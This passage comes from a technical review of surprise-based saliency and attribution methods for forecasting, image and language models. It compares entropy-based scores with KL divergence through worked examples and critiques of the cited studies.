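The nod is the correct answer only because it removes the uncertainty about the next speaker. The preprint calls such windows "salient by construction". The test is therefore useful for checking that the calculation finds the largest change in uncertainty, but it cannot show whether a change in uncertainty is the right definition of saliency. That would require an example in which different definitions pick out different moments.

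Raman and colleagues then replaced the perfect forecaster with a trained model. Saliency was again higher around the nod, but it stayed below 0.001, whereas it had reached about 20 with the perfect forecaster. Every saliency map has a highest point, and the method includes no test of whether that point exceeds ordinary fluctuation.

The researchers also applied four attribution methods, including DeepSHAP and integrated gradients, to the trained model's predicted means and standard deviations. None highlighted the nod. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also averaged the attributions over all features at each moment. Positive and negative effects can cancel when averaged, so a flat curve does not show that the moment had no effect.

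The first real dataset, MatchNMingle, records 92 people at a cocktail party. The researchers chose three-second windows in which someone leaves a conversation and examined the 20 seconds before. In one case, the salient moments came when the person about to leave looked away from the group. In another, a person stopped nodding and looking at the speakers shortly before leaving. Based on the first case, they hypothesize that looking away from the group predicts leaving it, but they say this needs proper testing.

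That caution is justified because the score shows when the forecast became more or less certain, but not which person or movement was responsible. A human had to watch the video and decide that the turn of the head was the relevant event. Raman and colleagues criticise other saliency maps for leaving the interpretation "in the eye of the beholder", but their own map also relies on the viewer for this part of the interpretation. To support the hypothesis, someone would also need to count how often people look away and then stay.

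The traffic experiment used the Trajectron++ model on scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset. At one intersection, the method's salient moment was when the model became more certain that a bus would turn instead of continuing straight. Such results are useful for checking when a model becomes confident in a prediction. But this example is weak evidence for the method, because a gain in certainty is what the score measures.

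### When the forecast changes but its certainty does not

Suppose a model gives a pedestrian a 90% chance of passing on the left and a 10% chance of passing on the right. The next frame can change this forecast in several ways. The table compares the squared change in entropy with the KL divergence of the new forecast from the old one.

| New forecast (left/right) | Change in entropy | Squared change | KL divergence |
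|---|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | −0.39 bits | 0.15 | 0.10 bits |
| 50/50 | +0.53 bits | 0.28 | 0.74 bits |
| 10/90 | 0 bits | 0 | 2.54 bits |

The complete reversal matters most to anyone approaching this pedestrian, and it has by far the largest KL divergence, but its squared change is zero.

The score still partly detects a gradual reversal. If the probability of left falls from 90% to 70%, 50%, 30% and then 10%, the entropy first rises and then falls. The four squared changes in entropy are 0.17, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.17, so the score is lowest in the middle, when the more likely side changes.

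The same thing happens with continuous forecasts. Suppose a buoy drifts along a line, moving each minute by a random distance with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. A forecast ten minutes ahead is centred on the buoy's present position and has a variance of 10. A minute later, the forecast for the same moment has a variance of 9, so the entropy has fallen by ½ log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.076 bits, wherever the buoy has moved.

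| Movement during the minute | Fall in entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 metres | 0.076 bits | 0.004 bits |
| 1 metre | 0.076 bits | 0.076 bits |
| 5 metres | 0.076 bits | 1.81 bits |

The entropy-based measure is inspired by surprise, but oddly it gives a leap of 5 metres the same score as no movement at all, even though the leap is extremely improbable and moves the whole forecast by 5 metres.

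The buoy example also contains a trend that a user could mistake for a salient event. Between two minutes and one minute before the chosen moment, the entropy falls by half a bit. The squared change is about 43 times larger than it was at ten minutes, although the buoy's behaviour has not changed. A late peak in the saliency map may therefore mean only that the forecast has less time to cover. Comparing each score with the typical score at the same distance from the future window would help to distinguish this effect from a salient event.

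Raman and colleagues claim that a time step is salient if it changes the model's information about the future, but they allow that a step without such a change may be salient in some other sense. They measure information by entropy alone, so even a complete reversal of the forecast counts as no change, and a low score does not show that an observation was unimportant.

### Two measures with the same average

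Neuroscientists faced the same choice when they asked how much one response of a neuron reveals about what an animal sees or hears. Mutual information measures this only as an average over all possible responses. To score a single response, researchers have to split that average into parts, which they can do in more than one way.

The slides *Simple Measures of Visual Encoding vs. Information Theory* name two measures of how informative a single response is. **Specific information** is the fall in entropy, H[S] − H[S | r], where S is the stimulus and r is the response. **Specific surprise** is the KL divergence of the stimulus probabilities after the response from those before it, which is the same as Bayesian surprise. In the slides' example, stimulus 1 occurs three times as often as stimulus 2, and responses A and B each occur half the time. After response A, the two stimuli are equally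 likely. After response B, the stimulus is certain to have been stimulus 1.

| Response | Probability of stimulus 1 afterwards | Specific information | Specific surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 75% | | |
| A | 50% | −0.19 bits | 0.21 bits |
| B | 100% | 0.81 bits | 0.42 bits |
| Average of A and B | | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |

Both averages equal the mutual information, but the scores for each response are quite different. Specific information can be negative, as it is for response A, which makes the stimulus harder to guess. A response with a negative value can still move the probabilities in the right direction. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* points out that early evidence of a rare stimulus often does this while increasing the uncertainty. If the pedestrian who was 90% likely to go left is actually about to go right, a shift to 50/50 improves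 the forecast.

In *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, DeWeese and Meister (1999) proved that only one measure is additive, meaning that the information from successive observations adds up to the information from all of them together. According to the slides, that measure is specific information, which is the reduction in entropy. If the pedestrian's forecast goes from 90/10 to 50/50 and then to 10/90, the entropy rises by 0.53 bits and then falls by 0.53 bits. The total is 0, the same as for a direct change from 90/10 to 10/90. The KL divergences for the two steps are 0.74 and 0.53 bits, which add up to 1.27 bits, while the KL divergence for the direct change is 2.54 bits.

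Additivity is a good reason to prefer entropy for tracking the total information that a sequence of observations has revealed. It also makes a reversal score zero, because the total depends only on the entropy at the start and at the end. A researcher who wants to find when a forecast changed needs a measure that detects reversals, even if its values are not additive.

When the difference in entropy is squared, the scores of successive steps no longer sum to the total change, and their average is no longer the mutual information. A reversal of the forecast still scores zero, whereas KL divergence would detect it. Reporting the signed difference instead would restore additivity and show whether the forecast became more or less certain.

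The two measures are equal when all outcomes are equally likely beforehand. This is why the change from a 50% to a 90% chance of rain in the first section was 0.53 bits by either measure. Similarly, if the two possible next speakers in the simulated conversation count as equally likely, the nod provides 1 bit of specific information and 1 bit of specific surprise. The experiment therefore could not have favoured one definition over the other.

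The match between the averages also depends on correct probabilities. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) warns that the average information gain in real data can be negative when prior beliefs fit the data poorly. For example, a model that starts 99% sure of the wrong answer will usually become less certain as it sees more data. Scores from a badly calibrated forecaster describe how its predictions change, which may differ from what can be learned about the world from the observations.

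### Dividing a shift among the inputs

Three years before the conference paper, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, had proposed a score based on KL divergence. Their method is called FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time. It is aimed at models that update a prediction as several measurements arrive together, such as a hospital model that receives a patient's heart rate, temperature and blood pressure every hour. FIT divides the work between two KL divergences:

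FIT score = D(new forecast ‖ old forecast) − D(new forecast ‖ forecast with only this measurement added).

The first divergence measures how far all the new measurements together move the forecast. If they raise the predicted risk of an emergency from 10% to 90%, for example, this divergence is 2.54 bits. The second measures how much of that shift remains unexplained if the model receives only one of the measurements.

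| Measurement | Risk with only this measurement added | Unexplained shift | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 80% | 0.05 bits | 2.48 bits |
| Temperature | 10% | 2.54 bits | 0 bits |
| Blood pressure | 5% | 3.43 bits | −0.89 bits |

The heart rate explains nearly all of the change, the temperature explains none, and the blood pressure alone would have moved the forecast in the opposite direction. The forecast reversed, so its entropy is the same before and after, but FIT still detects the shift and attributes it to a measurement.

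The formula gives the expected fall in log loss from adding one measurement, using the model's own full forecast in place of the true answer. FIT is therefore close to loss-based attribution, but requires no labels. If the full forecast is wrong, a measurement gets credit for moving the model toward the wrong conclusion. That is appropriate for explaining the model, but not for judging whether the measurement is useful.

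To find the forecast when only one of the next measurements is known, Tonekaboni and colleagues train a second model to predict those measurements from the past. They use it to draw plausible values for the unknown measurements, given the known one, and average the resulting forecasts. This is the conditional replacement described in the previous section, so it avoids impossible combinations only to the extent that the second model is accurate.

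FIT was tested on simulated data where the important observations are known. In the simplest set, a spike in one of three series changes the label. In the two harder sets, a hidden state determines which series matters, and an observation counts as important only if it belongs to that series and occurs when the state changes. The table gives two scores for each method. AUROC is the chance that an important observation ranks above an unimportant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUPRC reflects how many of the top-ranked observations are important.

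| Data | FIT: AUROC | Best other method: AUROC | FIT: AUPRC | Best other method: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 0.968 | 0.943 | 0.866 | 0.932 |
| Hidden states | 0.798 | 0.565 | 0.171 | 0.041 |
| Switching features | 0.720 | 0.590 | 0.159 | 0.048 |

FIT did much better than the alternatives on the harder datasets, while a form of occlusion had the highest AUPRC on the spike data. FIT's large advantages should be qualified somewhat, because the harder datasets define importance in a way that rewards methods that look for change. Between changes of state, the relevant series still determines the label, but its observations count as unimportant, so a method that correctly reports this continuing influence would score lower.

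Raman and colleagues did not include FIT in their comparison. Its first term could replace the squared slope in their method with few other changes. The term would then measure the KL divergence between successive forecasts of the same future window. The divergence has a simple formula for normal distributions, and the method would still need no labels or artificial inputs. FIT also conditions on everything observed so far instead of a sliding window, so an old cue does not drop out and produce a second peak.

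*NVExplain* (2026) compares the model's internal states, rather than its forecasts, before and after the window moves. Each state is a list of numbers representing the input, and the basic score is the distance between the two lists. This score could detect a reversal that leaves the entropy unchanged. But an internal state can also change without affecting the output, and the distance has no natural unit such as the bit.

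Scoring observations in the order they arrive affects which one gets the credit. If a listener nods and the speaker then glances at that listener, both events reveal the next speaker, but the nod gets all the credit because it came first. This correctly identifies when the model could first make the prediction, but it is misleading as an account of what the model relies on, since the model could have used the glance if it had missed the nod.

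Shapley values share the credit between such events. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) computes these values separately for each input at each moment and shows how each input's influence varies across the forecast period. The paper reports that scoring inputs one at a time gives too little credit to information that another input could supply. The method uses the forecast error, so it can explain a forecast only after the true values arrive.

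### What "task-agnostic" leaves to the user

Raman and colleagues call their saliency "task-agnostic" because it needs no error metric, but the user's choice of future window can determine the result. For example, a nod is salient if the window contains a change of speaker, but not if the same person is certain to keep talking throughout, because there is then no uncertainty about the speaker for the nod to reduce. Their diagram of the procedure includes a variable for the human's choice of windows.

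Saliency also depends on which outputs the model forecasts. In the conversation, the forecast covers the head movements and speaking status of everyone present, and the entropy combines them all. A moment could be salient because it makes clear where a bystander will look, even if the user only wanted to know who would speak next. Restricting the entropy to the next speaker's identity would solve this but make the target even more specific.

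The scale of measurement can change the result. As the researchers point out, multiplying every predicted value by a constant does not affect the saliency map, because it adds the same amount to the entropy at every position. Other conversions, such as taking logarithms, can affect it. Suppose a model first predicts that a car will travel at about 10 metres per second, give or take 10%, and then at about 20, again give or take 10%. The spread in metres per second has doubled, so the entropy rises by 1 bit. On a logarithmic scale the spread is unchanged, so the score is zero. KL divergence gives the same value on both scales.

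*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "task-agnostic" differently. It applies the term to methods like its own system, TimeX++, which explains why a classifier gave a recording a particular label. TimeX++ treats the classifier as a black box, so it can work with classifiers for many purposes, but each explanation still depends on a label.

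Their approach also shows that a measure can use information theory and be entirely task-specific. The information bottleneck principle looks for a part X′ of the input X that minimises

I(X; X′) − α I(X′; Y),

where Y is the label and α is a positive weight. The first term favours keeping little of the input and the second favours keeping whatever helps to predict the label. A startling event that says nothing about the label adds to the first term without helping the second, so the best explanation leaves it out.

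Both quantities are hard to compute for long recordings, so Zheng and colleagues use substitutes. For the label, they check whether the classifier's prediction stays the same. For compactness, they give every cell of the input a probability π of being kept and penalise its KL divergence from a fixed probability r. The default for attribution is r = 0.5, which penalises π = 0 and π = 1 equally, so this term alone does not make the explanation small. A further penalty favours unbroken stretches of time over scattered moments.

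*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) applies the principle to forecasts and builds the selection into the forecaster. A budget limits how much of the past can pass through, and as it tightens, the model has to rely on the most informative observations instead of the whole history. The explanation is then part of the calculation that produces the forecast, but the user has to train a new model and cannot explain an existing one.

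### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Raman and colleagues also describe their explanations as counterfactual. They draw on Tim Miller's division of explanatory questions into three kinds. Associative reasoning infers unobserved events from observed ones, interventionist reasoning changes the situation to see whether an event still happens, and counterfactual reasoning does the same with alternative causes. In their method, the alternatives are other observed windows, and they ask whether the model's information about the future would have been different if it had been given one of them instead.

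This is reasonable as a statement about the model. A trained model is a function, so feeding it another window shows what it would have predicted from that window.

Two real windows can differ in many ways at once. As a listener starts to nod, someone else may shift position or look up, and a comparison with the previous window shows the combined effect. To find out what the nod contributed, a researcher would need the same window without the nod, which the recording does not contain.

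Raman and colleagues answer that they use "counterfactual" as it is used in contrastive explanation, where it means an alternative outcome, and not as it is used in causal inference. A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than another, such as why the model expects the pedestrian to pass on the right rather than the left. Entropy is poorly suited to that question because it stays the same when two outcomes exchange probabilities. The frame that reversed the forecast from left to right would therefore score zero, even though it would be the natural answer.

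Recent work on time series usually reserves the term for something more specific. *SurvCF(t)* (2026), which deals with predicting machine failures, describes a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the input that would lead to a different, desired outcome. Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026), in *ConTex*, apply the same idea to forecasts. The user sets lower and upper limits for the desired forecast, and the system looks for an altered history x′ that

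minimises R(x′, x) subject to the forecast from x′ staying within the limits.

R adds up the size of the changes and the share of time steps they affect. A grid operator might use this to find how recent demand would have to differ for tomorrow's predicted peak to stay below a limit. The result gives both the time steps to change and the size of the changes, while a saliency score gives only the time steps.

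Earlier methods ran a new search for every recording. Voets and colleagues train one network to generate the changes directly, which takes about 0.007 seconds. Across all 16 combinations of four forecasting models and four datasets, the network was best at reaching the desired forecast, and it made the most compact changes in 14. It isolates a change, but it does not explicitly require the altered history to be realistic, so it may produce a change that could never occur, which is the opposite of the sliding window's weakness.

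TimeX++ links the two kinds of explanation to avoid that problem. It first finds the part of the recording that supports the classifier's label, then searches for a counterfactual that changes only that part. It also penalises altered recordings that do not resemble real data. Without such limits, the search often finds meaningless noise that happens to change the label.

Zheng and colleagues say that this verifies the attribution causally. If changing the selected part changes the label, the classifier does respond to that part. But because the search changes only the selected part, it cannot show whether a smaller change elsewhere would also have changed the label.

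Any such test concerns the model's behaviour, not the events it describes. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) warns that readers may take an accurate attribution to mean that a promotion caused sales, when it shows only that the model relied on the promotion data. Raman and colleagues likewise call the salient moments "candidate causes" that experts should test in controlled experiments. In a conversation, for example, a listener may nod because they have already decided to speak. The nod would then predict the change of speaker without causing it, and asking people to nod more often would not give them more turns.

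## Surprise read from classifiers and generative models

Surprise depends on expectations, which the measures described so far take from a single picture, a collection of pictures or an explicit set of hypotheses. A trained neural network could supply them instead, because its parameters reflect regularities in its training data. A classifier gives probabilities for labels, whereas a generative model, which learns to produce or reconstruct data, gives predictions about the image itself.

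### Giving a classifier the wrong label

Sun, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2020), in *Implicit Saliency in Deep Neural Networks*, obtain a saliency map from an ordinary image classifier by giving it labels that conflict with its answer. They draw on psychological evidence that violated expectations attract attention, including Horstmann's experiment with an unexpected colour. For a classifier with N categories, the method works as follows:

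1. Run the image through the network and record the probability of each category.
2. Treat one category, i, as the correct label and compute the loss, −log pᵢ.
3. Differentiate this loss with respect to the values in one of the network's inner layers, and take absolute values. Each filter in the layer detects one pattern at every location, so the derivatives form a rough map.
4. Repeat this for all N categories, including the network's own answer, and average the maps.
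5. Reduce the average where the N maps differ widely, then average over the filters.

The loss in step 2 is the Shannon surprise of a label. If the classifier gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.1% for a photograph of a car, that label carries about 10 bits of surprise. But the researchers supply the same N labels for every photograph, ordinary or bizarre, whereas in Horstmann's experiment the unexpected thing was on the screen.

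The derivative in step 3 shows how close the method is to task-specific attribution. If sⱼ is the score for category j before the network converts scores into probabilities, the derivative of the loss for label i is

Σ pⱼ ∂sⱼ − ∂sᵢ.

When the network is nearly certain of "car", this is approximately ∂s(car) − ∂s(aeroplane), which measures what separates a car from an aeroplane. This is the same kind of comparison as asking "why husky and not shih-tzu?" The final map averages these comparisons over all the alternatives. A region that affects no category's score gets zero, even if it looks unusual.

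With only two categories, A and B, the conflicting labels add no information before step 5. Label A gives p(B) × |∂s(A) − ∂s(B)|, and label B gives p(A) times the same quantity. The two probabilities sum to one, so the average is always half of |∂s(A) − ∂s(B)|, an ordinary gradient map for the difference between the scores. A thousand categories provide more comparisons, but all still come from the classification task.

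### Predicting gaze without a measure of surprise

Sun and colleagues tested their maps on MIT1003, a set of 1,003 photographs with recorded eye movements. To compute their main score, normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), they rescaled each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged its values at the points where people looked. A map unrelated to gaze scores about 0. The table compares implicit saliency with two attribution methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, on four versions of the ResNet classifier. Grad-CAM weights each filter's activations by their average gradient for the predicted category. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network.

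| Network | Implicit saliency | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.34 |

Implicit saliency scores highest in every row, but Grad-CAM comes within 0.07 without using conflicting labels. Maps made from the filters' activations, without derivatives, score 0.32 lower than implicit saliency on average. The derivatives therefore seem to matter more than the conflicting labels.

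Sun and colleagues also call their results comparable to those of networks trained on human gaze. In their comparison, implicit saliency scores 0.80, ahead of DeepGaze II at 0.62 and ML-Net at 0.54. The scores for those two networks look too low, because Figueroa-Flores, Berga and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency for Free*, report 1.48 for DeepGaze II and 1.92 for ML-Net on the same photographs. They also report 1.02 for Itti, Koch and Niebur's 1998 contrast model. Differences in processing could explain some of the gap, so scores from the two papers aren't strictly comparable. Still, implicit saliency may be no better than a simple contrast model like the 1998 one.

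The claim of robustness needs a similar qualification. When Sun and colleagues heavily blurred the photographs, implicit saliency's score fell by 0.18, the smallest drop among five methods. But that is 22% of its original score, the same percentage drop as for the best gaze-trained network in their comparison, which still scored higher after blurring.

Figueroa-Flores and colleagues also provide a test of whether surprise is needed. They add a small branch to a classifier that outputs one number, S, for each location, and multiply the classifier's features there by 1 + S. They then freeze the rest of the network and train the branch to improve classification, without gaze data or a conflicting label. On MIT1003 the branch's maps score 0.86, or 1.17 with a general preference for the centre of the image added.

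A map's success at predicting gaze is therefore poor evidence that it measures surprise. People often look at objects, and a classifier has to use objects to name them, so a map of what helps classification will predict some fixations anyway. The branch even did well on 230 artificial pop-out displays. It scored 1.11 there, while every gaze-trained network scored below 1, although an older hand-designed model reached 1.46.

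### Surprise as a change in the parameters

*Stochastic Surprisal* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2023) applies a similar idea to the network's parameters. It treats every possible label as an equally likely "action" and computes how the parameters would have to change to accommodate each label, without actually changing them. The method produces a long list of derivatives for each image instead of a map, so it can't show which part of the image was surprising.

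They connect this quantity to the free energy principle, Karl Friston's theory that the brain perceives and acts in ways that limit surprise. The connection is loose. They write a classifier's usual loss as the KL divergence between the label and the prediction plus the prediction's entropy, and call the entropy surprisal. For a prediction of 90% dog and a label of "dog", the loss is 0.15 bits, which is the divergence alone. Their formula would give 0.62 bits because it adds the prediction's entropy.

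In the classifier version, the researchers use the squared difference between the output and the assumed label. For a weight that connects feature k to output j in the last layer, the derivative is

2(yⱼ − aⱼ)zₖ,

where zₖ is the feature, yⱼ is the output, and aⱼ is 1 for the assumed label and 0 otherwise. The outputs themselves depend only on the features, so the list contains no information about the image that the features lack. Prabhushankar and AlRegib pass it to a second, smaller network, which they train with the true labels to recognise distorted images. They report a statistically significant improvement, but some of it could come from the extra layers.

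The version for autoencoders is closer to surprise at the image itself. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The loss is the reconstruction error plus some penalties, so it needs no label, and its derivatives show how the network would have to change to reproduce the image. Prabhushankar and AlRegib use these derivatives to judge image quality by comparing a distorted image with the original. Like Bayesian surprise, the measure is based on how the model would change, but it doesn't compare probabilities before and after the change.

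### Filters that respond more or less than usual

In *Explaining Failure*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues base their expectations for an image on the training images in its category. They measure how much each filter in the last convolutional layer contributes to the category's score by multiplying the filter's activation by the gradient and averaging over the image. Doing this for all training images gives a distribution of contributions for each pair of category and filter. On a new image, a filter is surprising if its contribution exceeds the 99.9th percentile for the image's true category. If the contribution falls below the 0.1th percentile and the filter usually matters for that category, they call this "expectation", meaning that an expected feature is missing.

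This measures rarity, so some filters will pass the threshold by chance. Typical images would average 0.5 surprising filters among the 512 in VGG16, an older classifier, and 2 among the 2,048 in ResNet50.

In one example, VGG16 labels an image of goldfish as a roundworm. The most surprising filter responds to one of the fish, but the training images that activate that filter most show wheels. Removing that fish corrects the label. In another example, the network fails to recognise a Gila monster, a kind of lizard, on red ground. The missing feature is pale ground around the animal, and painting the ground white corrects the label. A heatmap that only showed the network using the lizard would not reveal that the pale ground was missing.

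The broader results are harder to interpret. For each image, Hartley and colleagues average how far each filter's contribution falls above or below its usual level. The average was negative for 87% of VGG16's errors and 90% of ResNet50's, but for only 46% and 48% of their correct answers. The researchers conclude that most errors come from missing features rather than distracting ones.

However, the average has a rank correlation of at least 0.998 with the network's score for the true category. This is largely due to the formula, because adding up the filters' contributions nearly reproduces the score. The finding therefore means that misclassified images usually get a below-average score for their true category. A distracting feature could also have raised a rival category's score.

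Hartley and colleagues also blanked out the regions that most activated the most surprising filter. This corrected 5,116 of VGG16's errors, about 36%, compared with 4,554 when they used ordinary gradients to choose the regions. An error counted as corrected if any of 44 combinations of region size and number of regions worked. The best single combination corrected 1,459, compared with 1,180 for ordinary gradients. The experiment didn't include randomly chosen regions, which might also correct some errors over 44 attempts.

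Of the classifier methods, this one most plausibly measures surprise at something in the image. It also depends most on the task, because it requires the true category to determine what is unusual. The same wheel-like shape would not be unusual if the label were "bicycle".

### Errors in filling in a hidden part

Inpainting error measures how hard part of an image is for a generative model to predict. The model fills in a hidden part of the image, and the error is the difference between its version and the original. Reconstruction error is similar, but the model receives the whole image and has to reproduce it from a compressed code.

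If a model's prediction for a pixel is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the Shannon surprise of the actual value x is (x − m)²/(2σ²) + ln σ, plus a constant. Squared prediction error therefore ranks pixels by surprise only if σ is the same everywhere. Suppose the model predicts a plain wall with σ = 1 and foliage with σ = 10. An error of 5 is then about 10 nats more surprising on the wall than in the foliage, although an error map would show the two as equal.

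In *Analyzing Atypical Local Features in Museum Artifacts using Generative Image Inpainting*, Kinoshita, Kuwata and colleagues (2026) use inpainting on photographs of drums, masks and kokeshi (Japanese wooden dolls) to find what is distinctive about a region's craftwork. To study dolls from Yamagata, for example, they fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion on dolls from everywhere else. The model then stands in for an observer who knows such dolls but has never seen one from Yamagata.

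The researchers hide one part of an object, such as a doll's torso, and have the model fill it in five times. The score is the average LPIPS difference between the results and the original. LPIPS compares images by their features in a neural network and is 0 for identical images. The researchers tested 60 objects, with five of each type from each of four regions.

| Hidden part | Score | What the model produced |
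|---|---|---|
| Shell of an Indonesian drum | 0.739 | More cords, arranged differently |
| Nose of a Vietnamese mask | 0.614 | A plausible nose without the painted pattern |
| Torso of a doll from Miyagi | 0.613 | A different decorative pattern |
| Nose of a Kenyan mask | 0.452 | A similar plain nose |
| Torso of a doll from Yamagata | 0.430 | Similar stripes |
| Head of an Iranian drum | 0.426 | A similar surface in a slightly different colour |

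The high scores mostly come from convincing objects with the wrong details, which is what a measure of unexpected detail should find. But drum shells had the highest average of any part, 0.642, and Kinoshita and colleagues acknowledge that a larger hidden area leaves the model with less information. They collected no human judgments, so the scores don't show what museum visitors would find surprising.

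It would also help to score the same parts with a model that had trained on the region as well. Comparing the two sets of scores would cancel the effect of size and leave the effect of not having trained on the region's style. That effect could be small, because the base version of Stable Diffusion may already have trained on similar objects. Comparing the five fillings with one another would show how uncertain the model was. If it produces five different floral patterns, a sixth in the original is not especially surprising, even though it matches none of them.

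The model's expectations can also be wrong because of how its training photographs were framed. At first, it painted a face on the dolls whichever part was hidden, because most of the photographs had a face near the centre. Kinoshita and colleagues solved this by training on separate pictures of heads and bodies.

### Patches that don't fit the rest of an image

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Biomedicine Discovery*, look for small signs of disease that normal tissue might obscure. Their method, SCAN, needs no generative model. An encoder turns each patch of a medical image into a list of numbers, xᵢ, and SCAN summarises the dominant content of the image as a direction u of length 1. It then removes the part of each patch that lies along this direction:

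rᵢ = xᵢ − (xᵢ · u)u.

The length of the residual rᵢ is the patch's surprise, and patches with longer residuals get more weight. For example, if u is (1, 0), a patch at (4, 1) has a residual of length 1 and a patch at (2, 3) has one of length 3. With the simplest setting of the weighting formula, the second patch gets 88% of the weight. SCAN adds the weighted residuals to the overall description of the image.

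The expectations here come mainly from the image itself, as in Bruce and Tsotsos's model. A small lesion in healthy tissue should stand out, but if diseased tissue filled most of the image, the remaining healthy patch might stand out instead.

Tang and colleagues added SCAN to three existing systems that sort unlabelled images into known and new categories. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on four collections of medical images when the known categories are normal and the new ones abnormal.

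| System | Known: without SCAN | Known: with SCAN | New: without SCAN | New: with SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelEx | 58.9 | 76.4 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| SimGCD | 55.0 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| LegoGCD | 63.5 | 64.1 | 33.3 | 37.4 |

SCAN helped SelEx a lot. It helped the other two systems little or not at all, except for LegoGCD on new categories. Tang and colleagues also tested SCAN on discovering rare diseases and new subtypes. In all three settings, the average gain across systems was larger for known categories than for new ones, which is odd for a method designed to highlight novelty. These tests measure how well the systems sort images, not whether the patches with the highest surprise contain the lesions.

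### Unusual images that a model finds easy

Kinoshita and colleagues note that anomaly detection by reconstruction assumes that a model trained on normal data can't accurately reproduce unfamiliar patterns. This assumption can fail even in a tiny autoencoder. Suppose every training image has two equally bright pixels, with values from 0 to 10, and the model stores their average and outputs it for both. An image with both pixels at 100 is far outside the training data, but the model reproduces it perfectly. An image with pixels at 4 and 6 is much closer to the training data but gets an error of 1 at each pixel.

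Using the probability that a model assigns to an image doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the television snow has 10,000 pixels whose brightnesses are independent and normally distributed around mid-grey. The most probable frame is uniformly grey. A typical frame has about 5,000 nats more surprise, yet the grey frame would startle a viewer used to snow.

The same thing happens with trained models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of generative model on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. The researchers attributed this partly to the house-number pictures' lower variance, which makes them resemble the grey frame.

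One remedy is to test whether an image's surprise is unusually high or low. For the snow, the standard deviation of the total surprise is about 71 nats, so the grey frame lies about 71 standard deviations below the average. This detects the anomaly, but the score now measures how atypical the surprise is, and low surprise can indicate an anomaly as much as high surprise can.

### Influence on a representation without labels

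Dispensing with labels does not in itself turn attribution into a measure of surprise. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, explain encoders, which turn an input x into a list of numbers f(x) called a representation. Attribution methods usually need a single output to explain, and no entry in this list has an obvious meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore define one number for any altered input x̃,

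g(x̃) = f(x) · f(x̃),

and apply a standard method such as integrated gradients to g. The dot product is large when the altered input has a representation similar to the original. If f(x) is (2, 1), for instance, g starts at 5. Removing one input might change the representation to (0, 1), which lowers g to 1 and gives that input a score of 4.

This number can fail to reflect a large change in the representation if the change is at right angles to the original. For example, if removing an input changes the representation from (2, 0) to (2, 3), g stays at 4 and the score is zero.

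To test the method, Crabbé and van der Schaar masked the highest-scoring inputs to three encoders, one each for handwritten digits, heartbeats and small photographs. This shifted the representations much more than masking random inputs did. The result confirms that the scores find influential inputs, but ranking inputs by influence can give the opposite order from ranking them by surprise, even in the same model.

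Suppose an autoencoder receives the alarm and switch signals from the earlier example, each coded as 0 or 1, but can store only one number. To keep the squared error low, it stores the switch, whose variance is 0.25, and ignores the alarm, whose variance is about 0.01. It therefore always reconstructs the alarm as its average, 0.01. The table shows the results when the alarm rings while the switch is on, with average values as the attribution baseline.

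| | Alarm | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 0.98 | 0 |
| Label-free attribution | 0 | 0.5 |

The error is large because the representation leaves the alarm out, and the attribution is zero for the same reason.

The training task affects the scores even when it uses no labels. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared encoders trained on digits to reproduce images, remove noise, fill in missing parts or classify. The correlations between their attribution maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. The classifier's maps differed from the others about as much as those differed from one another, so replacing classification with another task changes what counts as important, but importance still depends on the task.

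A user can also choose the target after training. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, do this with a variational autoencoder (an autoencoder that can also generate new images) trained on photographs of faces. To study hats, they subtract the average representation of faces without hats from the average for faces with them, which gives a "concept vector". The dot product of this vector with a new image's representation measures how strongly the image expresses the concept, and the derivative of this score with respect to each pixel gives the map. Training the autoencoder required no labels, but the map is specific to hats, and someone first has to pick out the photographs that contain them.

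Brocki and Chung checked their maps by inserting coloured squares into some of the photographs and retraining the model. The maps highlighted blue squares but missed black ones completely, even though the concept score separated images with and without a black square just as well. Because the representation had encoded the black squares, Brocki and Chung attribute the failure to how the gradients were calculated.

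## When the task is prediction itself: language and video models

In the example of the alarm and the switch, surprise belonged to the inputs and loss to a separate target, so the two were easy to tell apart. A language model has no separate target. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and training adjusts it to predict each token from the ones before. The loss for a token is

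−log p(token | earlier tokens),

which is also the token's Shannon surprise. A map of surprise over a text is therefore the same as a map of the model's errors.

Researchers use this to test models without asking them questions. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) compares the surprise of alternative completions, such as "The answer is X" and "The answer is Y". It also cites Hale's 2001 proposal that people find a word harder to process in proportion to its surprise.

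But attribution also asks which earlier tokens made a prediction what it was, and the loss can't answer that.

### A token as target and as input

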